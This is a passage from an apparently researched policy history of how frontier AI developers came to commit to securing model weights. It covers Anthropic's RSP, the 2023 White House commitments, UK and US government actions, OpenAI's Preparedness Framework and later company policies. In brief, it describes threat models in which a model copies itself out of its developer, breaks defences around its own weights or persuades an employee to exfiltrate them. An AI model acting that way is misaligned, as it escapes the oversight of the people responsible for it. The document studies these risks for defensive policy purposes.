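| ASL-3 | Checks for signs of an earlier break-in | Common practice, undated | General |
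| ASL-3 | Blocking malicious queries and unmonitored use | None found | Queries |
| ASL-3 | Limits on queries for each set of credentials | None found | Queries |
| ASL-3 | Rules enforced by software | Two large technology companies, as an ideal | General |
| ASL-3 | Approval by several people | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | General |
| ASL-3 | Only approved software on staff devices | Common practice, undated | General |
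| ASL-3 | Experienced, well-funded security staff | Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019 | General |
| ASL-3 | Penetration tests and a standing red team | Two large technology companies | General |
| ASL-3 | Decoys | Common practice, undated | General |

By this count, 24 of the 31 measures are general practice, four concern the weights, and three concern queries. General practice makes up 13 of the 15 measures at ASL-2 and 11 of the 16 at ASL-3. Splitting the appendix differently might change the totals, but it would be hard to split it so that most of the measures were specific to AI.

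Four of the general measures have a community essay as their earliest precedent, but this is very weak evidence of where they came from. Ladish and Heim called their controls "low-hanging fruit", so they were recommending things that security people already knew about. The entry for staff is slightly stronger evidence of community influence, because Zabel and Muehlhauser mainly asked for more security specialists in 2019, but security chiefs usually want more staff anyway.

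I found no precedent for the three measures on queries. Online services commonly limit how often a customer can call them, but monitoring for attempts to imitate a model is specific to AI. RAND's study covered imitation as well as theft, so its draft is the most likely immediate source.

All four measures on weights have some precedent in DasSarma's interview with 80,000 Hours, about eighteen months before the RSP. The interview is therefore important evidence about where these measures came from, since existing standards explain them less well than the rest of the list.

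### The staff who came before Clinton

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 31 March 2022, host Rob Wiblin said that DasSarma was responsible for computer and information security at Anthropic and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of its systems. Asked why security was a priority, DasSarma first said that a file of a couple of gigabytes can cost millions of dollars to produce, which makes it very attractive to thieves. DasSarma then gave a safety reason, that much AI research can be used for harm as well as good, so protecting weights and code becomes more important as models grow more powerful.

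DasSarma advised companies to limit who has direct access to the weights and to watch for odd behaviour. For example, software should raise an alert if all the employees work in San Francisco and someone tries to open files from Omaha. DasSarma also recommended putting old copies of a model saved during training into encrypted cold storage, where restoring a file takes several hours and can trigger an alarm. DasSarma described the shielded and guarded rooms in which the US military develops secure software, and warned that developers inside them need their own copies of all the documentation and software they usually get online. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 mentions rooms of this kind.

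Wiblin also asked whether companies should avoid training models that would be disastrous if they leaked. DasSarma said many labs were thinking about this, and that the difficulty of securing models was "one of the reasons why we wouldn't want to train such models". DasSarma thought people would often build them anyway, so it was important to develop defences. This exchange took place about a year before ARC Evals began working out what companies should promise. DasSarma was answering a leading question and gave no threshold or commitment, but the answer shows that someone responsible for Anthropic's security had already connected the decision to train a model with the security of its weights.

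DasSarma was also close to the safety community and had co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that was building a computing cluster for academics who work on AI safety. The interview is therefore no better than Ladish's career for separating staff influence from community influence. But DasSarma called the question of how quickly AI might advance somewhat beyond their expertise and described their role as mainly infrastructure. The advice on storage and access sounds like it came from a systems engineer who understood how valuable the files were.

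Ladish was on the security team when he and Heim published their essay about two months later. He wrote that the views were their own and did not represent Anthropic's. He recalled in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he was working on field-building at the time, trying to find more people for AI security, which is close to the essay's purpose. But he also installed controls, and he had learned security work at ordinary companies, as a security engineer at Concur Technologies and as head of security for Reserve, a cryptocurrency company. In his first security job, he scanned thousands of computers for known flaws and told the engineering teams which to fix first. Some of the industry's standard security practice may well have reached Anthropic through a member of the safety community.

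Ladish recalls that he and Ben Mann were the whole security team, which is hard to reconcile with Wiblin's description of DasSarma's job. Ladish may not have counted DasSarma because DasSarma's job was mostly infrastructure, or the arrangements may have changed during the spring.

No public document shows that Ladish or DasSarma worked on the RSP. Ladish had left before 2023, when the drafting took place, and neither name appears in the policy. The missing name is weak evidence about DasSarma, because Anthropic didn't name its own drafters. Clinton's authorship is undocumented too. Anthropic gave the head of information security a part in deciding whether to delete a dangerous model's weights, and Databricks credits Clinton with promoting the work of upholding the policy, but neither fact shows that Clinton helped write it. Through their jobs, all three had access to the people who would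 write the RSP or to those who set up the security it built on.

Ladish's view of source code suggests that he had limited influence on the controls. He told AXRP that, for catastrophic risk, source code is probably even more important than weights. Someone who steals the code and training methods can build a more powerful model and choose not to be careful, and code is easier to steal because the files are much smaller. Anthropic promised to protect code and restrict knowledge of its training techniques, but all seven AI-specific measures in its appendix concern weights or queries. Ladish may have come to this view after he left, but if he already held it in 2022, Anthropic chose a different emphasis.

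The case for community influence is stronger for a control that Anthropic adopted after 2023. Ladish told AXRP about a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research discussed strict limits on how much data can leave a data centre. Such limits work because model weights are very large files. If a cable physically can't carry more than one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic's later report on putting ASL-3 into practice listed such limits among its security measures, alongside two-party authorization and control of the software on staff devices. The 2023 appendix has versions of those two, but no limit on outgoing data. RAND's final report also recommended limits on output, however, so the idea may have come from there rather than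 from Greenblatt.

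## How much came from governments?

Two months before the RSP took effect, Anthropic promised the US government that it would protect its model weights. The promise was one of eight voluntary commitments that Anthropic made on 21 July 2023 alongside Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the full text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Two of the eight concern security, and Anthropic copied much of the one on weights into the RSP.

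### What Anthropic took from the July commitments

The table compares the July commitment on weights with what Anthropic promised for ASL-2, the level it assigned to all its models in September.

| Subject | White House, July | Anthropic, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which weights | "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope" | "AI model weights" |
| Their status | "core intellectual property for their business" | "core intellectual property" |
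| Threats | "especially with regards to cybersecurity and insider threat risks" | The same, without "especially" |
| Access | "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | The same words |
| Insiders | "a robust insider threat detection program" | The same words |
| Standard for that program | "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" | None |
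| Storage | "an appropriately secure environment" | The same words |
| Purpose of secure storage | "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release" | The same words |

Anthropic even kept the phrase "with regards to", which many editors would change to "with regard to". It acknowledged the borrowing by linking the passage to the White House announcement.

The biggest change is which models the promise covers. The July commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, and the White House lists Claude 2 and GPT-4 among those already released. Read strictly, the commitment on weights didn't cover any model Anthropic was selling. In the RSP, Anthropic dropped this limit and applied the same protections to its current models.

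It also dropped the comparison with trade secrets. That standard was loose because each company decides how well to guard its secrets, but it would have barred companies from treating the weights as less important than their other valuable files.

The borrowing helps explain why Anthropic describes weights as property at ASL-2 and as a possible cause of catastrophe at ASL-3. The property language came from a text agreed to by seven companies, and most of them had never said that their future models might be too dangerous to let anyone steal.

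Anthropic's claim that its ASL-2 security measures are a superset of the July commitments seems correct. The other July commitment on security was to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, and Anthropic's appendix includes bug bounties. The appendix also ties access to job roles and restricts where weights can be stored. These three of the fifteen ASL-2 measures counted earlier have specific counterparts in the July text. The other twelve, such as supplier reviews and divided networks, do not, although the July phrase "an appropriately secure environment" is vague enough to include several of them.

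One of the safety commitments, in which the companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, may also have contributed. Anthropic promised that at ASL-3 it would have a process for sharing information about national security threats with other developers. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on GovAI's research blog, suggest that White House backing might ease worries that antitrust law would limit such cooperation. Neither the community essays nor a company's own security team could have offered that reassurance.

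### What the July commitments lacked

The July commitments set one security standard, with no levels, for every model more powerful than its competitors, whether or not the model could do anything dangerous.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers, with significant attention to whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. But as Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the commitments don't explain how test results would affect a decision to deploy, such as whether senior managers must see the results before deployment. They also don't explain how a company should decide whether to release its models' weights publicly, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others.

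Suppose a company had found in August 2023 that its new model could help a novice make a bioweapon, and that its network was easy to break into. Under the July commitments, it would have had to protect the weights as it protected its most valuable trade secrets, and to report its safety tests if it released the model publicly, but it could have started training a stronger model immediately. Under the RSP, it would have had to stop training stronger models until its security was good enough.

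Anthropic's March announcement and ARC Evals' early work on the rule both came before the July commitments, so Anthropic didn't get the structure of its policy from those commitments. The White House did leave room for such policies by noting that individual companies might make further commitments.

### Who wrote the July commitments?

No public source identifies who drafted the commitments or shows what any company proposed. The identical wording could therefore mean either that Anthropic copied language officials wrote or that it helped write that language and then reused it. If the three months Amodei spent on the RSP ran up to its publication, Anthropic was drafting its policy while the July text was being written.

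The public descriptions suggest a negotiation. The White House presented the commitments as ones the companies were making. The Associated Press report *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (Fortune, 2023) described them as "brokered" by the administration. A broker may write the terms or only get the parties to accept them, so the word doesn't show who wrote these.

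The evidence is better for particular items. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April 2023 to discuss cybersecurity risks. She also urged them to consider watermarks, which mark material as made by AI. The July text includes watermarking, so it contains at least one thing an official had asked for. It also reflects the companies' interests, since the commitment on model weights covers only "proprietary and unreleased" ones, which meant Meta could sign it and keep giving other weights away.

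The government had its own reasons to worry about theft. Ee and O'Brien report that Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Neuberger said the government had already given the companies cybersecurity briefings. The head of an intelligence agency would expect foreign spies to steal valuable technology without hearing it from the AI safety community. The officials' warnings are the best evidence that concern about theft by states could have reached the companies without that community, although neither Nakasone's nor Fick's name appears in the RSP.

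Governments and large companies both restrict secrets to people who need them and look for spies among their own staff, so the measures in the July commitment don't help settle who wrote it. Anthropic's lead systems architect recommended limits on direct access to weights in March 2022, over a year before the commitments.

The item on self-replication is a better clue. A security official would naturally think of computer worms, but an AI model that copies itself was a fairly unusual worry in 2023, and ARC Evals was the group best known for testing it. The worry probably came, at least indirectly, from the safety community. It could have come through a company, an official who followed the field, or published accounts of ARC Evals' tests, which were available by May. But the item is in the commitment on testing, and whoever suggested it may have had nothing to do with the one on weights.

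### The UK's request

The British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government, in early September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched formal engagement for the summit, and two representatives of the prime minister began discussions with other countries and several leading AI companies. In September, Donelan also asked the companies to publish their safety policies. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, issued on 27 October, does not give the day of the request, which may have come before or after the RSP was published on 19 September.

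The request covered nine areas, which the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety: companies AI safety policies* (2023) lists with links to the companies' answers. One was "security controls including securing model weights", so each company had to say something publicly about how it protected its weights. Another was "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risk as models become more capable.

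On the same day, the UK government published a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on what good answers might contain. Its advice on scaling closely resembles the RSP. A company should decide in advance what level of risk would require action, commit to specific protections at each threshold, and prepare to pause development or deployment if it reaches a threshold without those protections. It should also set lower "buffer thresholds" to avoid overshooting the dangerous ones, much as Anthropic had designed its tests to trigger early. The paper also connects scaling with theft, since merely developing a high-risk model can cause harm if someone steals it.

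Anthropic is very unlikely to have taken the structure of its RSP from this paper, which came out more than five weeks later. The government described the paper as consolidating ideas from companies, researchers and civil society, and its press release called responsible capability scaling something that several companies were "already putting into action". The government also said that many leading companies had committed in July to six of the paper's nine areas. Those six included weight security but not capability scaling, which was an addition.

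Anthropic acknowledged emerging government proposals in the RSP but didn't name them. British officials may have shared their thinking with the company in early September, but by then Anthropic had probably been drafting the policy for most of the summer.

The summit is more likely to have affected when the policies appeared. A company with a draft would have had a good reason to finish it before ministers and competitors met to discuss the subject, and a public request from a minister gave companies without one a reason to start. That would help explain why scaling policies appeared only in late 2023, although the warnings about theft dated from 2019. For Anthropic this is only a guess, because nobody there has publicly explained its choice of date.

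### The executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which made part of the voluntary approach mandatory. Under the Defense Production Act, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

The order defines this as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task is making it much easier for a non-expert to create a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer sells it with safeguards against such uses, which is close to Anthropic's reasoning about ASL-3.

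Each company had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. It also had to describe how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats" and report the results of its tests for dangers such as bioweapons and self-replication.

This rule required companies to report on their security but set no minimum standard for it. A company that kept its weights on a badly protected server could comply by disclosing that. Officials might then have pressed the company to fix the problem, but the rule did not require the company to stop training.

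The trigger also differed from that of the RSP, which used computing power only to decide when to test a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials can apply this kind of threshold without testing the model, and often before training starts, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

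President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the Commerce Department met its deadline, the duty had been in force for about a year. The companies' own policies didn't depend on the order, so the revocation left them in place.

| Date | Event | What it asked for on weights | Before Anthropic's policy? | Before OpenAI's? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | Limited access, insider threat detection, secure storage | Yes | Yes |
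| September 2023 | UK request to companies | A public account of how they secure weights | Unclear | Yes |
| 27 October 2023 | UK companion paper | Security as one of nine areas, with thresholds for scaling | No | Yes |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | Reports to the government on protection | No | Yes |

Only the July commitments definitely came before the RSP, but all of these texts came before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December. OpenAI was also one of the seven companies that made the July commitments, so any similarity between its ordinary security promises and Anthropic's may come from those commitments.

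### Did the community write the government's policy?

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the executive order. RAND had ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, so if the report was right, the government was less independent of the AI safety community than it looked.

Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized these reports in a September letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. According to Cruz, Politico had reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the duty to report on weights. Cruz also said that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

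According to Cruz, RAND replied that it had given initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with most of what Politico reported, because RAND's staff could have helped with the order without Matheny, its president, working on it, and "recommendations" can include suggested text. The disagreement is about how much RAND wrote and how much of that stayed in the final order, which an outsider can't determine without the drafts.

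Cruz also argued that the order includes all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND gave a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott co-wrote RAND's interim report on weights, so he is a plausible link between that study and the reporting duty. But the testimony came only six weeks before the order, when the White House may already have had a draft. A match could mean that officials took Alstott's advice, or that he was recommending things he knew or guessed they were planning.

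The letter is partisan and needs careful reading. Cruz presents the order as part of a plan to control speech. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also writes as if Matheny still sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though Matheny's term had ended nine months earlier.

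Cruz also pointed to Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND, which he said totaled $16 million. Open Philanthropy said some of that money went to research meant to inform policymakers, and it presumably hoped governments would use that research. But this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the order, saw a draft or chose any of its provisions.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its funding, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed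 the university. Moskovitz had also been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautions that his and Matheny's ties don't mean that the center or its donors dictated their opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. It connects Buchanan most closely with the restriction on selling advanced chips to China. It doesn't report that he drafted the July commitments or the executive order, and Matheny had left the White House more than a year before either appeared.

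| Claim | Best evidence | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAND staff helped with the executive order | Politico's report of written drafts, and RAND's acknowledgement of recommendations | Involvement, with its extent in dispute |
| RAND wrote the duty to report on weights | Reported work on section 4, and Alstott's part in the weights study | A plausible guess |
| Open Philanthropy shaped the order | Gifts to RAND | Association |
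| The safety community wrote the July commitment on weights | Officials' past employers, and the item on self-replication elsewhere in the text | Association and a weak clue |

The best-documented of these claims matters least for Anthropic, because Biden signed the order six weeks after the RSP took effect. RAND's draft report on model weights had already influenced Anthropic directly. The order could have affected OpenAI, which published its own policy in December and by then had to expect that it would soon be describing its security to the government.

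## Do other developers' policies have the same origins?

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's RSP took effect. The framework adopted the same general rule, that security must rise with capability, but made a single security promise, whereas the RSP had set out several levels. The other large developers that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had promised similar controls without that rule, so comparing them with Anthropic and OpenAI can help show which source each part of the policies came from.

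### One trigger instead of several levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, tracks four kinds of danger from a model: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It grades each one low, medium, high or critical, once with the model's safeguards and once without. The grade without safeguards guides how much security the model needs, which makes sense because a thief can remove the safeguards.

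OpenAI's main security promise, Asset Protection, applies once a model rates "high" in any of the four categories, not counting safeguards, or once OpenAI forecasts that it will. By the time the model reaches that level, OpenAI must have hardened its security with measures designed to stop people from getting around the safeguards by stealing the model. This "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving security controls higher priority. OpenAI's own security team decides what is needed.

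The framework therefore has one security requirement and no graded levels. OpenAI did promise to tailor security to models graded "high" or "critical", and it gave two scenarios. In the first, a newly trained model reaches "high" in persuasion, and the company secures it against the people likely to want it, probably including foreign disinformation groups. In the second, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, and the company must deal with "all newly relevant actors". Security would presumably rise again at "critical", but OpenAI didn't specify by how much or against whom.

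| Subject | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When stronger security is due | Before training an ASL-3 model | By the time a model reaches "high" without safeguards |
| Attackers | Non-state attackers at ASL-3, states in the ASL-4 sketch | "Relevant actors", with one example |
| Controls | About 31 measures | Three possible measures |
| If security isn't ready | Training pauses | No stated consequence |

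Suppose a half-trained model starts giving people with basic biology training real help in making a known weapon, which counts as "high" CBRN risk. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, and tests show that the refusals lower the risk to "medium". OpenAI may then release it and continue training. If the company still hasn't hardened its security, it has broken a promise, but nothing in the framework clearly requires it to stop. Anthropic would have to stop training in the equivalent situation.

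OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that would still be rated "critical" with its safeguards in place. It counted protection against theft among those safeguards, so it could in principle treat weak security as a reason to halt. But it assigns that rating by testing the safeguarded model, which shows what the model will do for a user and little about whether someone could steal a copy.

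OpenAI also considered theft by the model itself. A model can count as "critical" in autonomy by being able to copy itself out of the company "under current prevailing security", so the same model could be "critical" at a company with weak defences and only "high" at one with strong defences. OpenAI's illustrative tests include whether a model can break through an important layer of defence around its own weights and whether it can persuade an employee to copy them elsewhere.

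### Where OpenAI got the framework

OpenAI named no authors for its December framework. The person most clearly connected with it is Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist whom OpenAI put in charge of a new Preparedness team in October 2023. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI's announcement of the team, gave it the job of writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". The framework does that job, so it is almost certainly the same policy under a new name. The announcement also included a question about how malicious actors might use stolen OpenAI weights, so the company had raised the issue of theft publicly before it published any rule about it.

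In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December that much of OpenAI's understanding had come from iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. OpenAI also credited iterative deployment in the framework's introduction. That experience may well have shaped its tests and safeguards for users, but it is a less likely source for the security requirement, because a company doesn't learn how to keep a model's weights secret by releasing products.

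OpenAI acknowledged outside work on scaling policies in one sentence, which recognizes other organizations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and links to ARC Evals' post of 26 September. This is much weaker evidence of influence than Anthropic's statement that ARC Evals' framework had inspired its approach, because OpenAI could recognize the work without having used it. OpenAI didn't credit Anthropic, RAND or any community essay on security. It had an obvious reason not to promote a competitor's policy, so its silence about Anthropic is poor evidence that it ignored the RSP.

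OpenAI's wording is better evidence. In October, OpenAI listed "autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA)" among the dangers it would track. ARC Evals had used the same term and abbreviation in its September post, and had tested GPT-4 for this kind of ability before the model's wider release. OpenAI's concern with autonomy therefore very probably came in part from ARC Evals, as Anthropic's did.

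Other wording in OpenAI's policy suggests Anthropic's influence. OpenAI divided its safeguards into containment measures, for risks from possessing a model, and deployment measures, for risks from actively using one. Anthropic had divided risks the same way, under the same two names, three months earlier. In ordinary security work, "containment" usually means limiting the damage after a break-in, so two companies are unlikely to have independently chosen it to mean protecting a model against theft. Both companies also schedule their tests by effective compute, OpenAI after every doubling and Anthropic after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's drafters had very likely read the RSP or worked with people who used its vocabulary.

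Other developers also made choices of their own. Neither Anthropic nor ARC Evals' examples required stronger security because a model had become very persuasive. OpenAI's four grades have the same names as a standard set of severity ratings for software flaws, while Anthropic borrowed its levels from biosafety. But any risk manager might have picked those four words, so the match is very weak evidence that OpenAI's security staff designed the scale.

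There is no public record of ARC Evals advising OpenAI on the framework as it advised Anthropic on the RSP. Their documented contact was limited to the GPT-4 tests and *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Christiano and two OpenAI employees co-wrote with others in May. These show that people at OpenAI knew the general idea well before December, but not who brought it to Mądry's team.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a member of the safety community, wrote about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on LessWrong the day it was published. In *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* (2023), he called it OpenAI's responsible scaling policy, "though they don't call it that", and approved of deciding in advance how test results would affect security, deployment and development.

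OpenAI described the framework differently to governments. According to AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, its statement for the UK summit covered both its progress on the July commitments and its work on a Preparedness Framework. In December OpenAI again presented the framework as one way of meeting those commitments. The commitments can explain why OpenAI owed governments some account of its security, but not why it made security depend on a model's grade, because they contain no rule connecting security to test results. That rule most likely came from ARC Evals' design, either directly or through Anthropic.

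### Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning

OpenAI also had an employee from the safety community who warned that its security was too weak. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at the Future Fund, a foundation financed by Sam Bankman-Fried that supported work on biosecurity and AI. After the fund collapsed in November 2022 along with FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

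In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner says he wrote an internal memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or so board members. He says the board then apparently hassled the leadership about security, and he received an official warning from human resources, where someone told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

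OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. It told employees that he had leaked information, which he disputes. He says the company also told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it fired him instead of just warning him again. He recalls that leaders kept telling him security was their top priority but would not spend serious resources on it.

OpenAI's account is different. According to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a spokesperson said that the company appreciated his concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The company didn't deny that he had written a memo, and the newspaper also reported that he had sent one to the board. His warning is therefore well established, but the reason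 for his dismissal remains in dispute.

The same report described a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April and also told the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual and the stolen material included nothing about customers or partners.

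The newspaper treated this as the incident Aschenbrenner had alluded to, but the dates are hard to reconcile. He says the incident came a few weeks after his memo, while OpenAI says it dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined. He may have meant another incident that nobody has reported, or one of the accounts may have the order wrong. The breach matters to the framework's origins either way, because from April 2023 everyone at OpenAI had a concrete reason to worry about theft, whether or not they had heard of Aschenbrenner.

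He also wrote a second document, on the "preparedness, safety, and security measures" that OpenAI would need on the path to AGI, which might have contributed to the framework. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said he wrote it a couple of months after OpenAI's superalignment announcement in July 2023. That would be around September, before OpenAI announced the Preparedness team. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* implies a later date, months after OpenAI published its Preparedness document, which would have been too late to contribute.

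So the document could have reached the people who planned the framework, and his description of it uses the word "preparedness". But he says he spent only a day on it, and he described it in 2024, after OpenAI had used the word to name a policy. The text isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether he used the word at the time.

The framework contains only faint possible traces of his warnings. OpenAI lists "algorithmic secrets or model weights" as know-how to which it might restrict access, and Aschenbrenner uses almost the same pair of terms to describe his memo. But the RSP also protects training techniques, and the hacker had just stolen details of OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI had good reasons to include algorithmic secrets even without his memo. The framework omits his main concern, theft by a foreign government. If the memo had strongly influenced the drafters, they would probably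 have at least named states as attackers.

The crisis over Sam Altman's firing explains OpenAI's new rules about the board better than an employee's memo about poor security does. OpenAI promised that the board would receive reports "without needing to proactively ask" and could reverse decisions by the leadership. A month before the framework came out, the board had fired Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it, and he had returned within days. The rules would also be a natural response if board members had recently learned about poor security from the memo.

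Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell the story in his own favour. The interview came out on the day he released a series of essays that warned, among other things, about espionage at AI companies. He was also starting an investment firm, and Fortune (2025) described how he turned the essays into the investment thesis for a hedge fund. OpenAI had its own reputation to protect. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, which may be true even if Aschenbrenner was right that the investment was too small.

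In his case, a community warning about weight theft reached OpenAI's leaders and board in 2023, by a more direct route than anyone has documented for the 2019 or 2022 essays. The warning may have made the board pay more attention to security, but there is no good evidence that it changed the framework.

### Developers that promised the controls without the rule

Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had made the same July commitment on weights as Anthropic and OpenAI. In October they gave the British government an account of their safety policies. The government first named six companies, and its later list of published policies adds Inflection. Amazon's answers on the government's summit site, for example, have the headings "Responsible capability scaling" and "Security Controls, Including Securing Model Weights". The government had chosen these topics, so the headings don't show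 that Amazon would have raised either subject unprompted.

A better test is which companies later published a scaling policy, and when. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones before the Seoul summit in May 2024. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. The table combines the two editions with the promises already in force when the companies answered the British government.

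| Company | Promise on unreleased weights in force in October 2023 | Scaling policy before the Seoul summit | How it tied security to capability by December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Limited access, insider threat detection, secure storage (as Google) | Yes | Recommended security level for each threshold |
| Microsoft | The same | No | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
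| Meta | The same | No | At high risk, access only for a core research team |
| Amazon | The same | No | Extra security measures at critical thresholds |
| Inflection | The same | No | No policy on METR's list |

Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Inflection promised basic protection for their model weights but did not say they would strengthen it as models became more capable. They had far fewer visible links to the safety community than Anthropic or OpenAI. So a company could adopt ordinary security controls at the prompting of the White House or its own security staff, without anyone from the safety community persuading it that theft could be catastrophic.

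The rule follows community ties more closely. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, including employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none from the other four companies. Those three companies were also the first to publish scaling policies. If the first three had been chosen at random from the seven companies, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 35.

That number overstates the evidence because it assumes the companies are independent. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Authorship of one paper is also only one of several ways to measure ties to the community, and another measure might fit less well. With only seven companies, reclassifying one would change the result considerably.

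The pattern also has other explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had some of the most capable models in 2023, and a company that expects to reach dangerous capabilities first has the most reason to plan for them. Meta was giving away the weights of its best language models, so it would have had less reason to adopt a rule about theft. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, which probably explains why it published nothing later. The comparison supports the view that the rule came from the AI safety community, but most of the evidence still comes from the documents and credits from 2023.

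### Google DeepMind and RAND's levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the same month RAND released its final report on securing model weights. Version 3.0 of the framework, which METR quotes, uses security levels "in line with the RAND framework". Google DeepMind kept RAND's scale and decided which level each dangerous capability requires, whereas Anthropic had assigned RAND's measures to its own levels.

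It recommends level 2 for models that could significantly help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. It adds that the whole frontier AI field would have to adopt level 4.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew different conclusions from the same RAND work. Anthropic's ASL-3, which covers help with bioweapons, calls for security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind recommends one level lower for a similar danger. RAND had left the choice of level to developers.

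Google DeepMind's priorities are closer to those of the 2019 and 2022 essays, which focused mainly on the risk of a thief getting ahead in building AGI. Google DeepMind reserves its strongest security for models that can do AI research, which would help such a thief far more than models that can only give advice about pathogens. But by the time it set these priorities, the leading companies were already familiar with the danger of automated AI research, and OpenAI had included it in its 2023 framework. Google DeepMind's staff had also done much of the work on *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, so they did not need to get the idea from the essays.

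RAND and Google DeepMind may also have influenced each other. RAND thanked Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's security chief, for insights that contributed to its report, so the RAND levels that Google DeepMind adopted may partly reflect his advice.

### How far weight security had spread by December 2025

All three policies in METR's 2024 edition called for securing model weights. By December 2025, METR counted such provisions in eleven of the twelve published policies; the exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. It found capability thresholds in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

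| Weight security | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting development | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
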